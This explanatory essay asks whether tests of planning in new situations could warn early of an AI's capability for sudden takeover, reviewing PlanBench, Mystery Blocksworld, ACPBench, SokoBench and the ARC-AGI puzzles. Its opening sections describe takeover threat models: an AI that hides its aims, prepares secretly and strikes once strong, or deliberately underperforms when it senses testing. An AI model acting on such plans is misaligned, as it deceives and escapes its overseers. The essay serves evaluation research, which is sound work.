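# Tests of planning in new situations as early warnings of AI takeover capability

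## Why planning in new situations matters for takeover risk

In a sudden AI takeover, AI systems would seize decisive control over human affairs in one short, deliberate move. To succeed, they would have to make a plan that works in a situation nobody has faced before. Some people set the scenario aside because they doubt that current AI systems can do this. Researchers have built puzzles, games and long practical tasks that test this ability by measuring how well AI systems plan when they can't recall the answer from memory. Rising scores on such tests might serve as an early warning.

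The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the scenario its best-known form, which he calls the treacherous turn. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI system that cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the book, divides his takeover story into four phases: researchers build a system that helps to improve itself, the system comes to do most of that work itself, it prepares in secret with a robust long-term plan, and it carries out the plan openly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, likewise expects a hostile AI to show no sign of its aims until it is nearly certain to win once it strikes openly.

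Other routes to disaster don't require such a plan. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes humans gradually losing influence as AI replaces their work and judgement in the economy, culture and the state. These institutions serve people partly because they depend on people, so a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related process, in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

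Familiar kinds of harm could also grow to a dangerous scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the examples of biological weapons and cyberattacks, where one motivated person with AI assistance might do what once took a team of experts. These methods have precedents, and a human supplies the intention. A poor score on a test of planning in new situations is therefore relevant to the risk of sudden takeover, but it doesn't rule out gradual loss of control or misuse.

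### Plans, world models and counterfactual simulation

Suppose a commuter arrives at her station in the evening and finds the line closed. A plan is a sequence of actions that gets her home, such as taking a bus to the harbour, catching a ferry across the bay, and walking for ten minutes. The plan is novel if she has never made the trip this way and knows nobody who has, so she has no stored solution or close precedent to follow. Her world model is the knowledge of the city that she can use to predict the results of her actions, including how long the bus takes and when the last ferry leaves.

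Counterfactual simulation means using that model to work out what would follow from actions she has not taken. Still on the platform, she calculates that the bus would reach the harbour at ten past six, after the last ferry leaves at six, and that she would be stranded. So she rejects the plan without having to try it and simulates another.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun gives a more formal version in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika. A world model takes the state of the world at time $t$ and an action the planner imagines taking, and predicts the state at time $t+1$: $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. Planning is then a search for a sequence of actions $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$ that leads from the present state $s_0$ to some state $s_n$ that meets the goal. The search is the hard part. With ten possible actions at each step, there are $10^{20}$ possible twenty-step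 plans, so a planner also needs a way to recognise bad branches early and abandon them.

### The argument for discounting sudden takeover

With these terms in hand, the case for setting the scenario aside is short:

1. A sudden takeover needs a plan without precedent that works on its first real attempt.
2. Such a plan needs counterfactual simulation.
3. Current AI systems lack counterfactual simulation.
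4. Therefore people can discount sudden takeover for now.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, so the interest lies in the premises.

People who believe in the takeover scenario say themselves that a takeover would have to succeed on the first attempt. In an essay hosted by MIRI, Yudkowsky observes that a developer can run millions of cheap training attempts in a safe environment, but that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at an act that changes the world, because people will notice. He infers that a system capable of such an act must generalise far beyond the situations in which it trained. His point covers any feat of that size, including ones that humans might want an AI to perform, so the same constraint would apply to an AI that attempted a takeover.

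It is less clear how unprecedented the plan would have to be. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from the same reading group, people argued over Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered a large empire with a few hundred men. One commenter objected that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have such help too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions in which the AI advised one side. In that case, many of the steps would have precedents and only the combination would be new. An AI system could also rehearse some of the steps, since a single failed phishing email alarms hardly anyone. The need for a new plan that works the first time is strongest for the open strike and weaker for the preparation.

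Making a novel plan seems, almost by definition, to require counterfactual simulation, because a planner with no stored solution and no second try must somehow work out what its actions would lead to. But the simulation need not happen inside one model. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, suggest candidate plans while separate programs check each one and return criticisms. The guarantee that a plan works comes from these checkers. If such a combination can plan, then showing that a language model cannot plan alone does not show that AI systems cannot.

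### Who has held that AI systems cannot plan

Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University made the most detailed case. They argued that because a language model takes the same time to produce each next word however hard the question is, it can't be reasoning in a principled way. They also tested models on the kind of problems that the International Planning Competition sets for planning software. Only about 12% of the plans from GPT-4, the best model they tried, ran without errors and reached the goal. Results fell further when they disguised the names of the objects and actions, which makes no difference to ordinary planning software. They concluded that the models were more likely retrieving approximate plans from memory than making them.

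They also tested whether a model could catch its own mistakes, as a planner that simulates outcomes should be able to. The task was graph colouring, where the solver must colour a set of points so that no two linked points match. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Letting it criticise and revise its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. The group suspected that many researchers who had reported planning in language models had mistaken general knowledge about plans for plans that someone could carry out. A wedding plan, for example, can look sound if nobody carries it out, because conflicts between its steps go unnoticed.

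LeCun bases his case on how the models work. He says a pure language model produces its answer one piece at a time without searching among possible outcomes, so its developers must train it for every situation it may encounter, and they always miss a long tail of questions. According to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, he told a lecture audience that existing systems understand the world less well than a housecat does. Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated* reports an interview in which he called the idea of an existential threat from AI "complete B.S." and listed planning among the abilities that language models lack.

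In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, criticized how AI systems were evaluated. With unlimited training data, he argued, developers can reach any level of skill at a task, and that skill then hides how poorly the system copes with anything else. He wrote that even the most advanced systems of the time arguably could not handle a broad range of situations their creators had not foreseen. Chollet was writing before today's chatbots and made no claim about what language models can never do.

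This evidence doesn't show that current AI systems lack counterfactual simulation. The 12% figure comes from 2023 models and may not hold for newer ones. The point about equal time per word applies much less to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and which can spend thousands more words on a hard problem than on an easy one. LeCun's claim is about "pure" language models. He grants that a system that generates many candidate answers and uses a second network to pick the best is already searching, though in a way he considers very primitive.

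The sceptics also disagreed about what follows from language models' inability to plan. Kambhampati and colleagues saw it as a reason to worry about the rush to let the models act in the world, because acting without planning can have unpleasant consequences. LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match human intelligence in every domain. Even on his view, then, an argument based on their inability to plan will eventually stop holding, and it would be useful to know when that point is near.

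### Three senses of "new"

A test can only help with this if its problems are new to the system taking it. "New" can mean very different things, and the commuter example illustrates three of them.

Suppose the city renames every station and line overnight but leaves the tracks and timetables alone, so yesterday's routes still work. A traveller who understands the network loses a few minutes matching names, while one who has only memorised "change at Central" no longer knows where to change. Kambhampati's group tested for this difference by disguising the names in their planning problems.

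Now suppose the names stay the same, but she has to get from a suburb she has never visited to an airport she has never used. This is a new instance of a problem whose rules she already knows. She has to put known facts together in an order that nobody has shown her. The difficulty can range from one change of train to a journey with thirty connections in which each choice restricts the later ones.

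Last, she might face new rules. Suppose she lands in a foreign city where the transport works in a way she has never seen. Perhaps trains reverse direction when a platform fills up, and nobody has posted the rules. She can't get across town by reasoning from her old world model. She has to act, watch what happens and build a new model as she goes, preferably without running out of money.

Chollet's scale is loosely similar. He distinguishes local generalisation (fresh examples of a familiar task), broad generalisation (unforeseen situations within a wide family of related tasks) and extreme generalisation (entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones). A problem can be new to a system even if its developers knew it well and prepared the system for it, so Chollet wants test problems that are unknown to both the system and its developers.

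On this scale, a takeover would be partly familiar and partly new. Physics, computer networks and governments would work as they do now, and written sources describe them at length, so much of the problem would be a very large new instance of known rules. But a system could not learn from any text how particular people and institutions would respond to a kind of attack they had never seen. A system might do badly at strange games with hidden rules and still be dangerous at planning in a world it has read about, or it might master small games and fail at a problem this complex.

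Whether a score can be taken at face value depends on contamination, held-out sets and the harness. Contamination is any advantage that training gives a system on a test that it would not have on new problems of the same difficulty. It ranges from seeing the answers to practising on thousands of very similar problems. To guard against it, testers can use a held-out set, which is a group of test items they keep secret from the people who train the systems. The harness is the software around a model in a test. It controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it may use, so the same model can score very differently in two harnesses.

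### What an early warning sign must do

An early warning sign is a measurable result that appears before a dangerous capability does, early enough for people to act on it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) has greatly influenced the search for such signs. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including long-horizon planning. It describes a model with this capability as able to make plans with many interdependent steps, adapt them to obstacles and adversaries, and apply the skill in "novel settings" without much trial and error. A sudden takeover would require very nearly these same abilities.

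An early warning has to appear before the danger. Planning is a sensible place to look for one because it is only one of several capabilities that would make a system dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine a number of dangerous capabilities, and Bostrom counts an AI's skill at strategy as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A system on its way to that level should pass modest planning tests long before reaching it. Developers can also test earlier models and small experimental ones to try to forecast what a larger model will do. These forecasts may fail because some capabilities emerge only at greater scale.

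The warning sign must also almost always appear when the danger is real. Testers may fail to draw out an ability that a model has. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out intermediate steps could greatly improve its results. Worse, a system that can tell when it is being tested may deliberately perform badly or behave well. In Bostrom's story, the sandbox tests look as good as they could until the researchers let the system out.

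False alarms also have to be rare, or people will stop heeding the warnings. A contaminated test readily produces false alarms, because a high score may reflect only practice. A high score on an uncontaminated test can also mislead. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objected to Bostrom that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power, and a brilliant planner without money, access or allies may be no threat to anyone. An easier test gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. Contamination can also lead people to dismiss a real warning, because they know that training can inflate scores.

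The sign must also come early enough to act on. The responses that Shevlane and colleagues suggest include studying why a capability emerged, changing the training method, training a smaller model instead, and delaying or pausing a training run. All of these are slow compared with a capability that appears between one model and the next. Their paper therefore recommends tests with a wide range of difficulty, so that scores rise gradually as models approach the dangerous level instead of jumping from near zero to near perfect. It helps if a developer or regulator has already set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it commits to act, because arguing over what a score means can use up the time the warning gave. A missed sign matters more when a company's main reason for calling a model safe is that it fails these tests, because missing the sign then means losing the safeguard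 itself.

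## PlanBench: stacking blocks under changed names

PlanBench is a collection of planning problems that Kambhampati's group first released in 2022. Its best-known results come from a toy task in which a hand stacks blocks on a table. One version of the task changes only the names of the actions and facts. For about two years, language models failed almost completely on the renamed version, and this was some of the best evidence that they couldn't plan.

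### How classical planning works

The task belongs to classical planning, a branch of AI much older than language models. A single agent acts in a world that changes only when it acts. The agent knows every relevant fact from the start, and each action always has the same result.

A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. A goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, write the result of taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

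$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

where $\mathrm{del}(a)$ and $\mathrm{add}(a)$ are the facts that the action deletes and adds. The agent can take the action only if all its preconditions are in $s$. A plan is valid if the agent can take every action when its turn comes and the last state contains the whole goal. A short program can check this one step at a time, so nobody has to judge whether a plan looks sensible.

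The formula is also a complete world model in LeCun's sense. The planner doesn't have to learn it, because it comes with the problem.

Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file defines the possible facts and actions, and a second lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. In Blocksworld, the block-stacking task, the action of lifting one block off another looks like this:

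```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?top ?under)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?top) (on ?top ?under))
  :effect (and (clear ?under) (holding ?top)
               (not (on ?top ?under)) (not (handempty)) (not (clear ?top))))
```

To take one block off another, the hand must be empty and the upper block must be clear, meaning nothing lies on it. Afterwards the hand holds that block and the lower one is clear. The other three actions are picking a block up from the table, putting it down on the table, and stacking it on another block.

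Suppose block C sits on block A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A good planner moves C aside and builds the tower from the bottom, putting B on C before putting A on B. It foresees that putting A on B first would achieve half the goal, but the hand would then have to take A off again to lift B onto C. This section's table gives the six steps in ordinary words and in the words of the renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld.

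| Step | Blocksworld | What is true afterwards | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | The hand holds C, and A is clear | Feast c from a |
| 2 | Put down C | All three blocks are on the table | Succumb c |
| 3 | Pick up B | The hand holds B | Attack b |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B is on C, and the hand is empty | Overcome b from c |
| 5 | Pick up A | The hand holds A | Attack a |
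| 6 | Stack A on B | A is on B, and B is on C | Overcome a from b |

The facts have new names too. A clear block is "province", a block on the table is "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", and a block in the hand is "pain". A block "craves" the block it lies on. The solver reads that object c craves object a, that there is harmony, and that the goal is for a to crave b and b to crave c. It also reads the full rules, for example that feasting is possible only when there is harmony, and that it ends the harmony.

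The new names should not matter to a system that can plan, because the possible states, the legal moves and the shortest plan are all the same as before. The system only has to track that step 3 requires harmony and that step 2 restores it, regardless of what "harmony" means.

### From near zero to half in one model

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported results on a fixed set of 600 problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. The best ordinary language model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them under their normal names. On the Mystery version, no ordinary language model reached 5%. Without a worked example to follow, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 54.8% under the normal names and none on the Mystery version. A safety filter blocked all of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers there as possibly dangerous, presumably because of words like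 "attack".

The group also gave GPT-4 the meanings of the changed names in the prompt, for example that "province" means clear. A system that can combine simple steps of reasoning should be able to translate the problem into blocks, solve it, and translate the answer back. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems.

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. Within about a week, Valmeekam and colleagues had tested it on the same 600 problems. It solved 97.8% of the plain ones and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. They suspected that the Mystery wording might have leaked into the model's training data, so they made another version in which every name was a random string of letters and digits. o1-preview solved 37.3% of those problems, while earlier models had solved none. The further drop may be a sign of contamination, but the new version also changed the format of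 the problems.

PlanBench worked poorly as an early warning, because a single model raised the best Mystery score from under 5% to over 50%, with no intermediate score to alert anyone.

o1-preview still struggled with larger problems. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems with normal names, all of which needed at least 20 steps, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28. The group noted that the preview seemed to have a limit on how long it could reason, which may have lowered its score.

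The model was also bad at noticing when a problem had no solution. The group made 100 problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal, such as requiring two blocks to each lie on top of the other. The model correctly called 27% of them unsolvable, but for 54% it produced a full plan, which could not work. With random names, it identified only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly rejected 11.5% of the solvable ones. In one case it claimed that a goal condition counted as met because it had been true earlier in the plan. A sudden takeover would depend on judging when to attempt something irreversible, and a system that can't tell a hopeless plan from a good one would judge this poorly.

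o1-preview was also expensive, at \$42.12 per hundred problems compared with \$0.44 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in every version, taking about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

### Fresh problems and scrambled names

By 2025 the original set was too easy under normal names, and its Mystery wording had been public for years. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new problems for *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025). They used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, elevators, planetary rovers and Sokoban, a box-pushing game. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran LAMA, a strong conventional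 planner, on a single processor core for up to 30 minutes per problem. They then repeated the whole test with the names replaced by random strings.

The paper has two versions that support different conclusions. The 2025 version covered GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The 2026 revision added newer models and stronger conventional planners.

| System | Version of the paper | Solved of 360, normal names | Solved of 360, scrambled names |
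|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 2025 | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 155 | 146 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 157 | 93 |
| Best conventional planner | 2026 | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 245 | 231 |

In the paper's first version, the best language model matched one good planner with normal names, but it solved about a quarter fewer problems when the names were scrambled. Corrêa and colleagues concluded that the models still relied on the meaning of words, though less than earlier models did. In the revision, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best conventional planner with normal names and came within three problems of it with scrambled names. It solved only 14 fewer problems with scrambled names than with normal ones.

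One wrong step makes a plan invalid, yet some of the valid plans in the 2025 version had more than 500 steps. Earlier, o1-preview had shown a limit of roughly 28 steps. In Blocksworld, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 21 of the 45 problems under normal names and 28 under scrambled ones, which is hard to explain if it depended on the names. The model had only one attempt at each problem, so some of that difference may be chance.

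The revision also weakens the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Blocksworld and three of the other domains despite the scrambled names. The scrambling left the structure intact, and a set of four actions that share one hand is fairly distinctive. A model that recognises Blocksworld can use whatever it has learned about it, such as the simple strategy of putting every block on the table and building upwards. *AlgoPilot* (2026), which includes Mystery Blocksworld in a new set of tasks, still describes the renaming as "preventing direct domain recognition", which is no longer a safe assumption for the strongest models.

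In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly by turning it into a problem about rewriting a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The table became the root of the graph, each tower became a branch, and the hand became a point with room for one arrow. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plan for some ordinary Blocksworld problems with more than 100 blocks in the goal, while LAMA began to have difficulty at about 25. In the graph version, Gemini began to fail at around 90 and failed consistently after 150.

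By the paper's own count, the model solved about 58% of one series of problems but found the shortest plan for only 21%, which fits badly with the claim that its plans stay at the theoretical best. Each tower in these problems also held at most one block that the goal required, so a solver could deal with the towers one at a time. When Bohnet and colleagues put two such blocks in each tower, the model solved about as many problems as before, but it found the shortest plan for only 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary.

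Bohnet and colleagues found that when the model succeeded, it wrote about 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning for every step of the shortest plan, however long the plan was. Summaries of its reasoning show it listing which blocks lie on top of the one it needs and clearing them in order. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the model simulates the problem step by step, though they can't rule out that it repeats a fixed pattern. If they are right, the model does a simple form of counterfactual simulation, which is direct evidence against the premise that current AI systems lack this ability.

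Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to be the newest model with published scores on scrambled planning problems. Nobody appears to have published results for the leading models of late 2026.

### Tests on which models still did badly

Models did worse on other planning tests from the same period, though these tests mostly used weaker models. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) used a minimal version of Sokoban in which the player stands at one end of a straight corridor, the goal is at the other end, and there is one box between them. The only solution is to keep walking in the same direction. The study tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B on corridors from 5 to 100 squares long. Performance declined once the solution took more than about 25 moves, and it almost collapsed in long corridors.

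Monti and colleagues attribute most of this to counting errors. If a model has a small chance $p$ of losing count at each square, its chance of getting through a corridor of length $\ell$ is about $(1-p)^\ell$. With $p$ at 1%, that is 78% for 25 squares and 37% for 100. They also let GPT-5-mini pass the puzzle to a conventional planner, which can't make an illegal move. This helped only a little, because the model often described a corridor of the wrong length. In the preprint, they called the decline a sign of a fundamental constraint on forward planning. In the published abstract, they more cautiously attribute it to errors that build up when a model writes out its answer in one pass.

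Their more cautious reading fits the other evidence better. GPT-5, a closely related model, wrote valid plans hundreds of steps long for Corrêa's group, which would have been impossible if it could look ahead only 25 moves. The difference is probably that PDDL gives every location its own name, whereas a drawn corridor is a row of identical characters that the model must count. In the tests with a planner, the SokoBench models also did worse on vertical corridors than on horizontal ones, although a corridor's direction doesn't change the planning required. The three models are well behind the best of late 2026, and results for newer ones don't seem to be available.

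*ACPBench Hard* breaks planning into eight smaller skills and has 130 open-ended questions on each. In one task, the model must list every action possible in a given state. In another, it must say what an action would change. A third concerns landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan has to make true at some point. In the three-block problem, "the hand holds B" is a landmark, because B starts on the table and the hand must pick it up to put it on C.

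Kokel and colleagues tested 15 models. The strongest, o1-preview, scored 89% on identifying the effects of an action and 80% on choosing a good next action, but only 44% on listing the possible actions. When it had to name an action that could never become possible, it scored 12%, and most of its correct answers were "none". They concluded that even the best models were still very far from planning reliably.

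The scores probably understate what the models could do. Answers were limited to 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for OpenAI's open models, and reasoning models often need much more. DeepSeek R1 scored 5% on listing the possible actions, below several models that don't reason at length. The marking was also strict, since one missing action made a whole list wrong. On finding the first faulty step in a plan, o1-preview scored 26%, but 86% of its wrong answers were off by exactly one step.

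Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave the same questions to newer models and looked for patterns in their mistakes. They tested open models from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and Granite 3.3 families, none larger than 27 billion parameters. A statistical model with two separate abilities explained the results best:

$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

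Here $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the AI model's two abilities, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ measure how much of each the question requires. The function $\sigma$ turns each difference between ability and requirement into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on the first part and a 10% chance on the second has a 9% chance overall.

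The first ability, operational reasoning, covers whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second, structural enumeration, covers what could ever become true and what every plan must pass through. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but hardly affected the second. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B scored 93% on finding faulty steps and 7% on naming an action that could never become possible.

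Huang and colleagues helped to locate the weakness by giving Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the facts that could become true, which raised its score on questions about such facts from 57% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly. A planner with this weakness might choose sensible next steps towards a goal it can never reach, much as o1-preview did with the impossible problems.

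The weakness may not extend to the best models. Huang and colleagues did not test the latest commercial systems, such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and they say that larger models might behave differently. The open models they used are small by comparison, and o1-preview's difficulty with long plans disappeared in larger and later models within about a year.

### What follows from failure and from success

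A model that solves a problem under its usual names but fails under new ones was probably relying on familiar words. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested this more carefully than most studies, by changing a growing share of the names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names, 47.5% with half the names changed, and 40% with all of them changed. The problems were otherwise identical, so the new names must have caused the drop. But 40 problems is a small sample, and Qwen 2.5 was already an old model when the paper appeared in October 2026.

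Familiar words can help a model, but Qwen still solved two problems in five when all the names were changed. New names can also make problems harder if they already have other meanings. *EvoPlan* (2026) pairs a language model with a plan checker, much as Kambhampati's group had proposed. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, this system solved every problem with gibberish names but only 76.7% of those with the misleading English names of Mystery Blocksworld. If losing familiar words were the only difficulty, gibberish should have been at least as hard. Part of the difficulty of Mystery Blocksworld may therefore come from having to ignore the normal meanings of words like "attack" and "harmony", which is a different skill from planning.

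The *EvoPlan* results also show that performance depends heavily on the system around the model. GPT-4o on its own solved none of the renamed problems in the same suite. Someone who tested only GPT-4o would have concluded that language models can't handle renaming, although a different model with a checker could already do so. For an early warning, the relevant score is that of the best available combination of model and surrounding system.

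Success is also hard to interpret. A model can't have memorized the answers to new problems, but its developers may have trained it on problems of the same kind. Blocksworld problems are convenient for training because a computer can generate them without limit and check the solutions automatically. Success on the ARC-AGI puzzles is hard to interpret for the same reason. Only the developers know how much of this training their models have had.

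Even a genuine success shows only that a system can plan with rules it has been given. The classical planners Fast Downward and LAMA have done this for many years, often at lower cost, and nobody considers them a takeover risk. People have even used classical planning to automate an adversary's attacks on a network, as in the Caldera domain that Corrêa and colleagues mention. Such programs are limited because a person must first write down every object, action and effect. They can't work out which actions are possible in an unfamiliar situation.

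A language model might supply this missing part. Valmeekam and colleagues observe that even ordinary language models are very good at translating problems between formats, and they suggest pairing one with a conventional planner. The model would describe the situation in PDDL, and the planner would search reliably for a plan. The pair would be only as good as the model's description, and both GPT-5-mini in its corridors and Qwen3.5-27B with its programs went wrong in describing the situation. A test that supplies a perfect description can't measure how well a model writes one.

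These tests give a system new names and new problems, but they also give it the rules, which players of the games in ARC-AGI-3 have to discover. Because of the strong results since 2025, the old Mystery scores are no longer a reason to believe that AI systems can't plan. The new results are much weaker evidence about whether a system could plan a takeover, because a takeover would involve hidden facts, uncertain outcomes and people who fight back, and classical planning assumes there are none of these.

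## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: hidden puzzles that training came to cover

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver has to work out each puzzle's rule from a few examples, whereas in PlanBench it is given every rule and has to find a plan. Chollet published the first set of puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he set up with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released a harder set in March 2025. Part of each set is secret so that nobody can train on it. The best language model score on the harder set still rose from about 3% to over 95% in a year and a half, and ARC Prize itself believes that training on similar puzzles contributed.

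### Finding a rule from a few examples

A puzzle consists of at least two pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and one or more test grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to the test grid, and has two attempts. Language models receive the grids as rows of digits, each of which stands for a colour. Here is a small invented example:

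```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
2 0 0     0 0 0      0 7 0     0 0 0      3 0 0
0 0 4  →  0 0 0      0 0 0  →  0 0 0      3 0 6  →  ?
0 0 0     2 0 4      1 0 0     1 7 0      0 0 0
```

In both examples, the coloured cells drop to the bottom of their columns. Neither example shows what happens when two coloured cells share a column, but most people would stack the 3s in the test grid because solid objects don't fall through each other. That gives an empty top row, a 3 at the left of the middle row, and a 3 and a 6 in the bottom row.

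Real puzzles can have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, but solving them takes only the same kind of knowledge about objects, shapes and small numbers, which children have by about age four. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), in which the foundation looks back on the series, reports that people spend about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds on one from the second. Puzzles in the second set may require applying several rules in order.

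These puzzles test finding rules much more than planning. In LeCun's notation, the solver has to find the function $f$ but never has to search for a sequence of actions. The solver's actions don't change the grid, and an early mistake never rules out a later option. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes what the two sets measured as "passive fluid intelligence". Even a perfect score is therefore weak evidence that a system can plan. The puzzles are still relevant to takeover risk, because a planner in an unfamiliar situation may also have to build its world model from only a few observations.

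Chollet designed the puzzles to fit a definition. In 2019 he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, as opposed to the skills it already has. For a single task, the core of his formula is

$$\frac{GD}{P + E}$$

where $GD$ is the generalisation difficulty (how far the task goes beyond what the system is ready for), $P$ is the relevant knowledge it starts with, and $E$ is the relevant experience it has gained since. If one system needs three examples to master a task and another needs a million, they may end up with the same score, but the first is far more intelligent by this measure. The trouble is that a tester sees the score and usually can't see $E$.

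The design was meant to keep $E$ small. Every puzzle has its own rule, so the answer to one doesn't help solve another. Each puzzle gives only a handful of examples, too few for learning methods that need masses of data. Official scores come only from held-out sets. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these for ARC-AGI-2, with 120 puzzles each. ARC Prize uses the "semi-private" set to test commercial models, because it has to send those puzzles to the developer's servers, where they might leak. It keeps the private set for the final scoring of its public contests, in which programs run offline.

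### How the scores rose

From 2019 to 2024, developers improved language models at most other tasks mainly by adding data and computing power, but the models still did badly on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, a team called the ARChitects won with 53.5% using test-time training, which means briefly retraining a model on each puzzle's examples.

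OpenAI's reasoning models then overtook the contestants. In December 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% when it used far more computing power. ARC Prize also reported in its announcement that OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles (about 300 of the 400), and that nobody had yet tested a version without that training. *ARC-AGI-2*, the May 2025 paper that introduced the harder set, reported that o3 scored about 3% on it.

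| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Winner of the first contest | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% |
| Late 2024 | The ARChitects, contest winners | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | o3-preview | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7–87.5% |
| May 2025 | o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | about 3% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winners | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% |
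| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from ARC Prize, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The contest results came out on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed ARC Prize's 85% target and that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score and confirms that it comes from hidden puzzles. Both commercial models and contestants have now scored above 90%, so the test is close to saturation. ARC Prize is already working on ARC-AGI-4, a test of whether AI systems can come up with new ideas.

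The rise on ARC-AGI-2 was a more useful warning than the sudden jump on Mystery Blocksworld, because it included intermediate scores of 24%, 38% and 54%. What those scores were a warning of depends on how the systems achieved them.

### Four kinds of contamination

The crudest kind is a leaked test item, where a hidden puzzle and its answer get into the training data and the system can recall the answer. Chollet and colleagues admit that the semi-private puzzles carry some risk of this, but no one has shown that it happened. Leaks can't easily explain the contest results. Under ARC Prize's rules for 2026, programs had no internet access during the evaluation, and contestants had to publish their code before they received their private scores.

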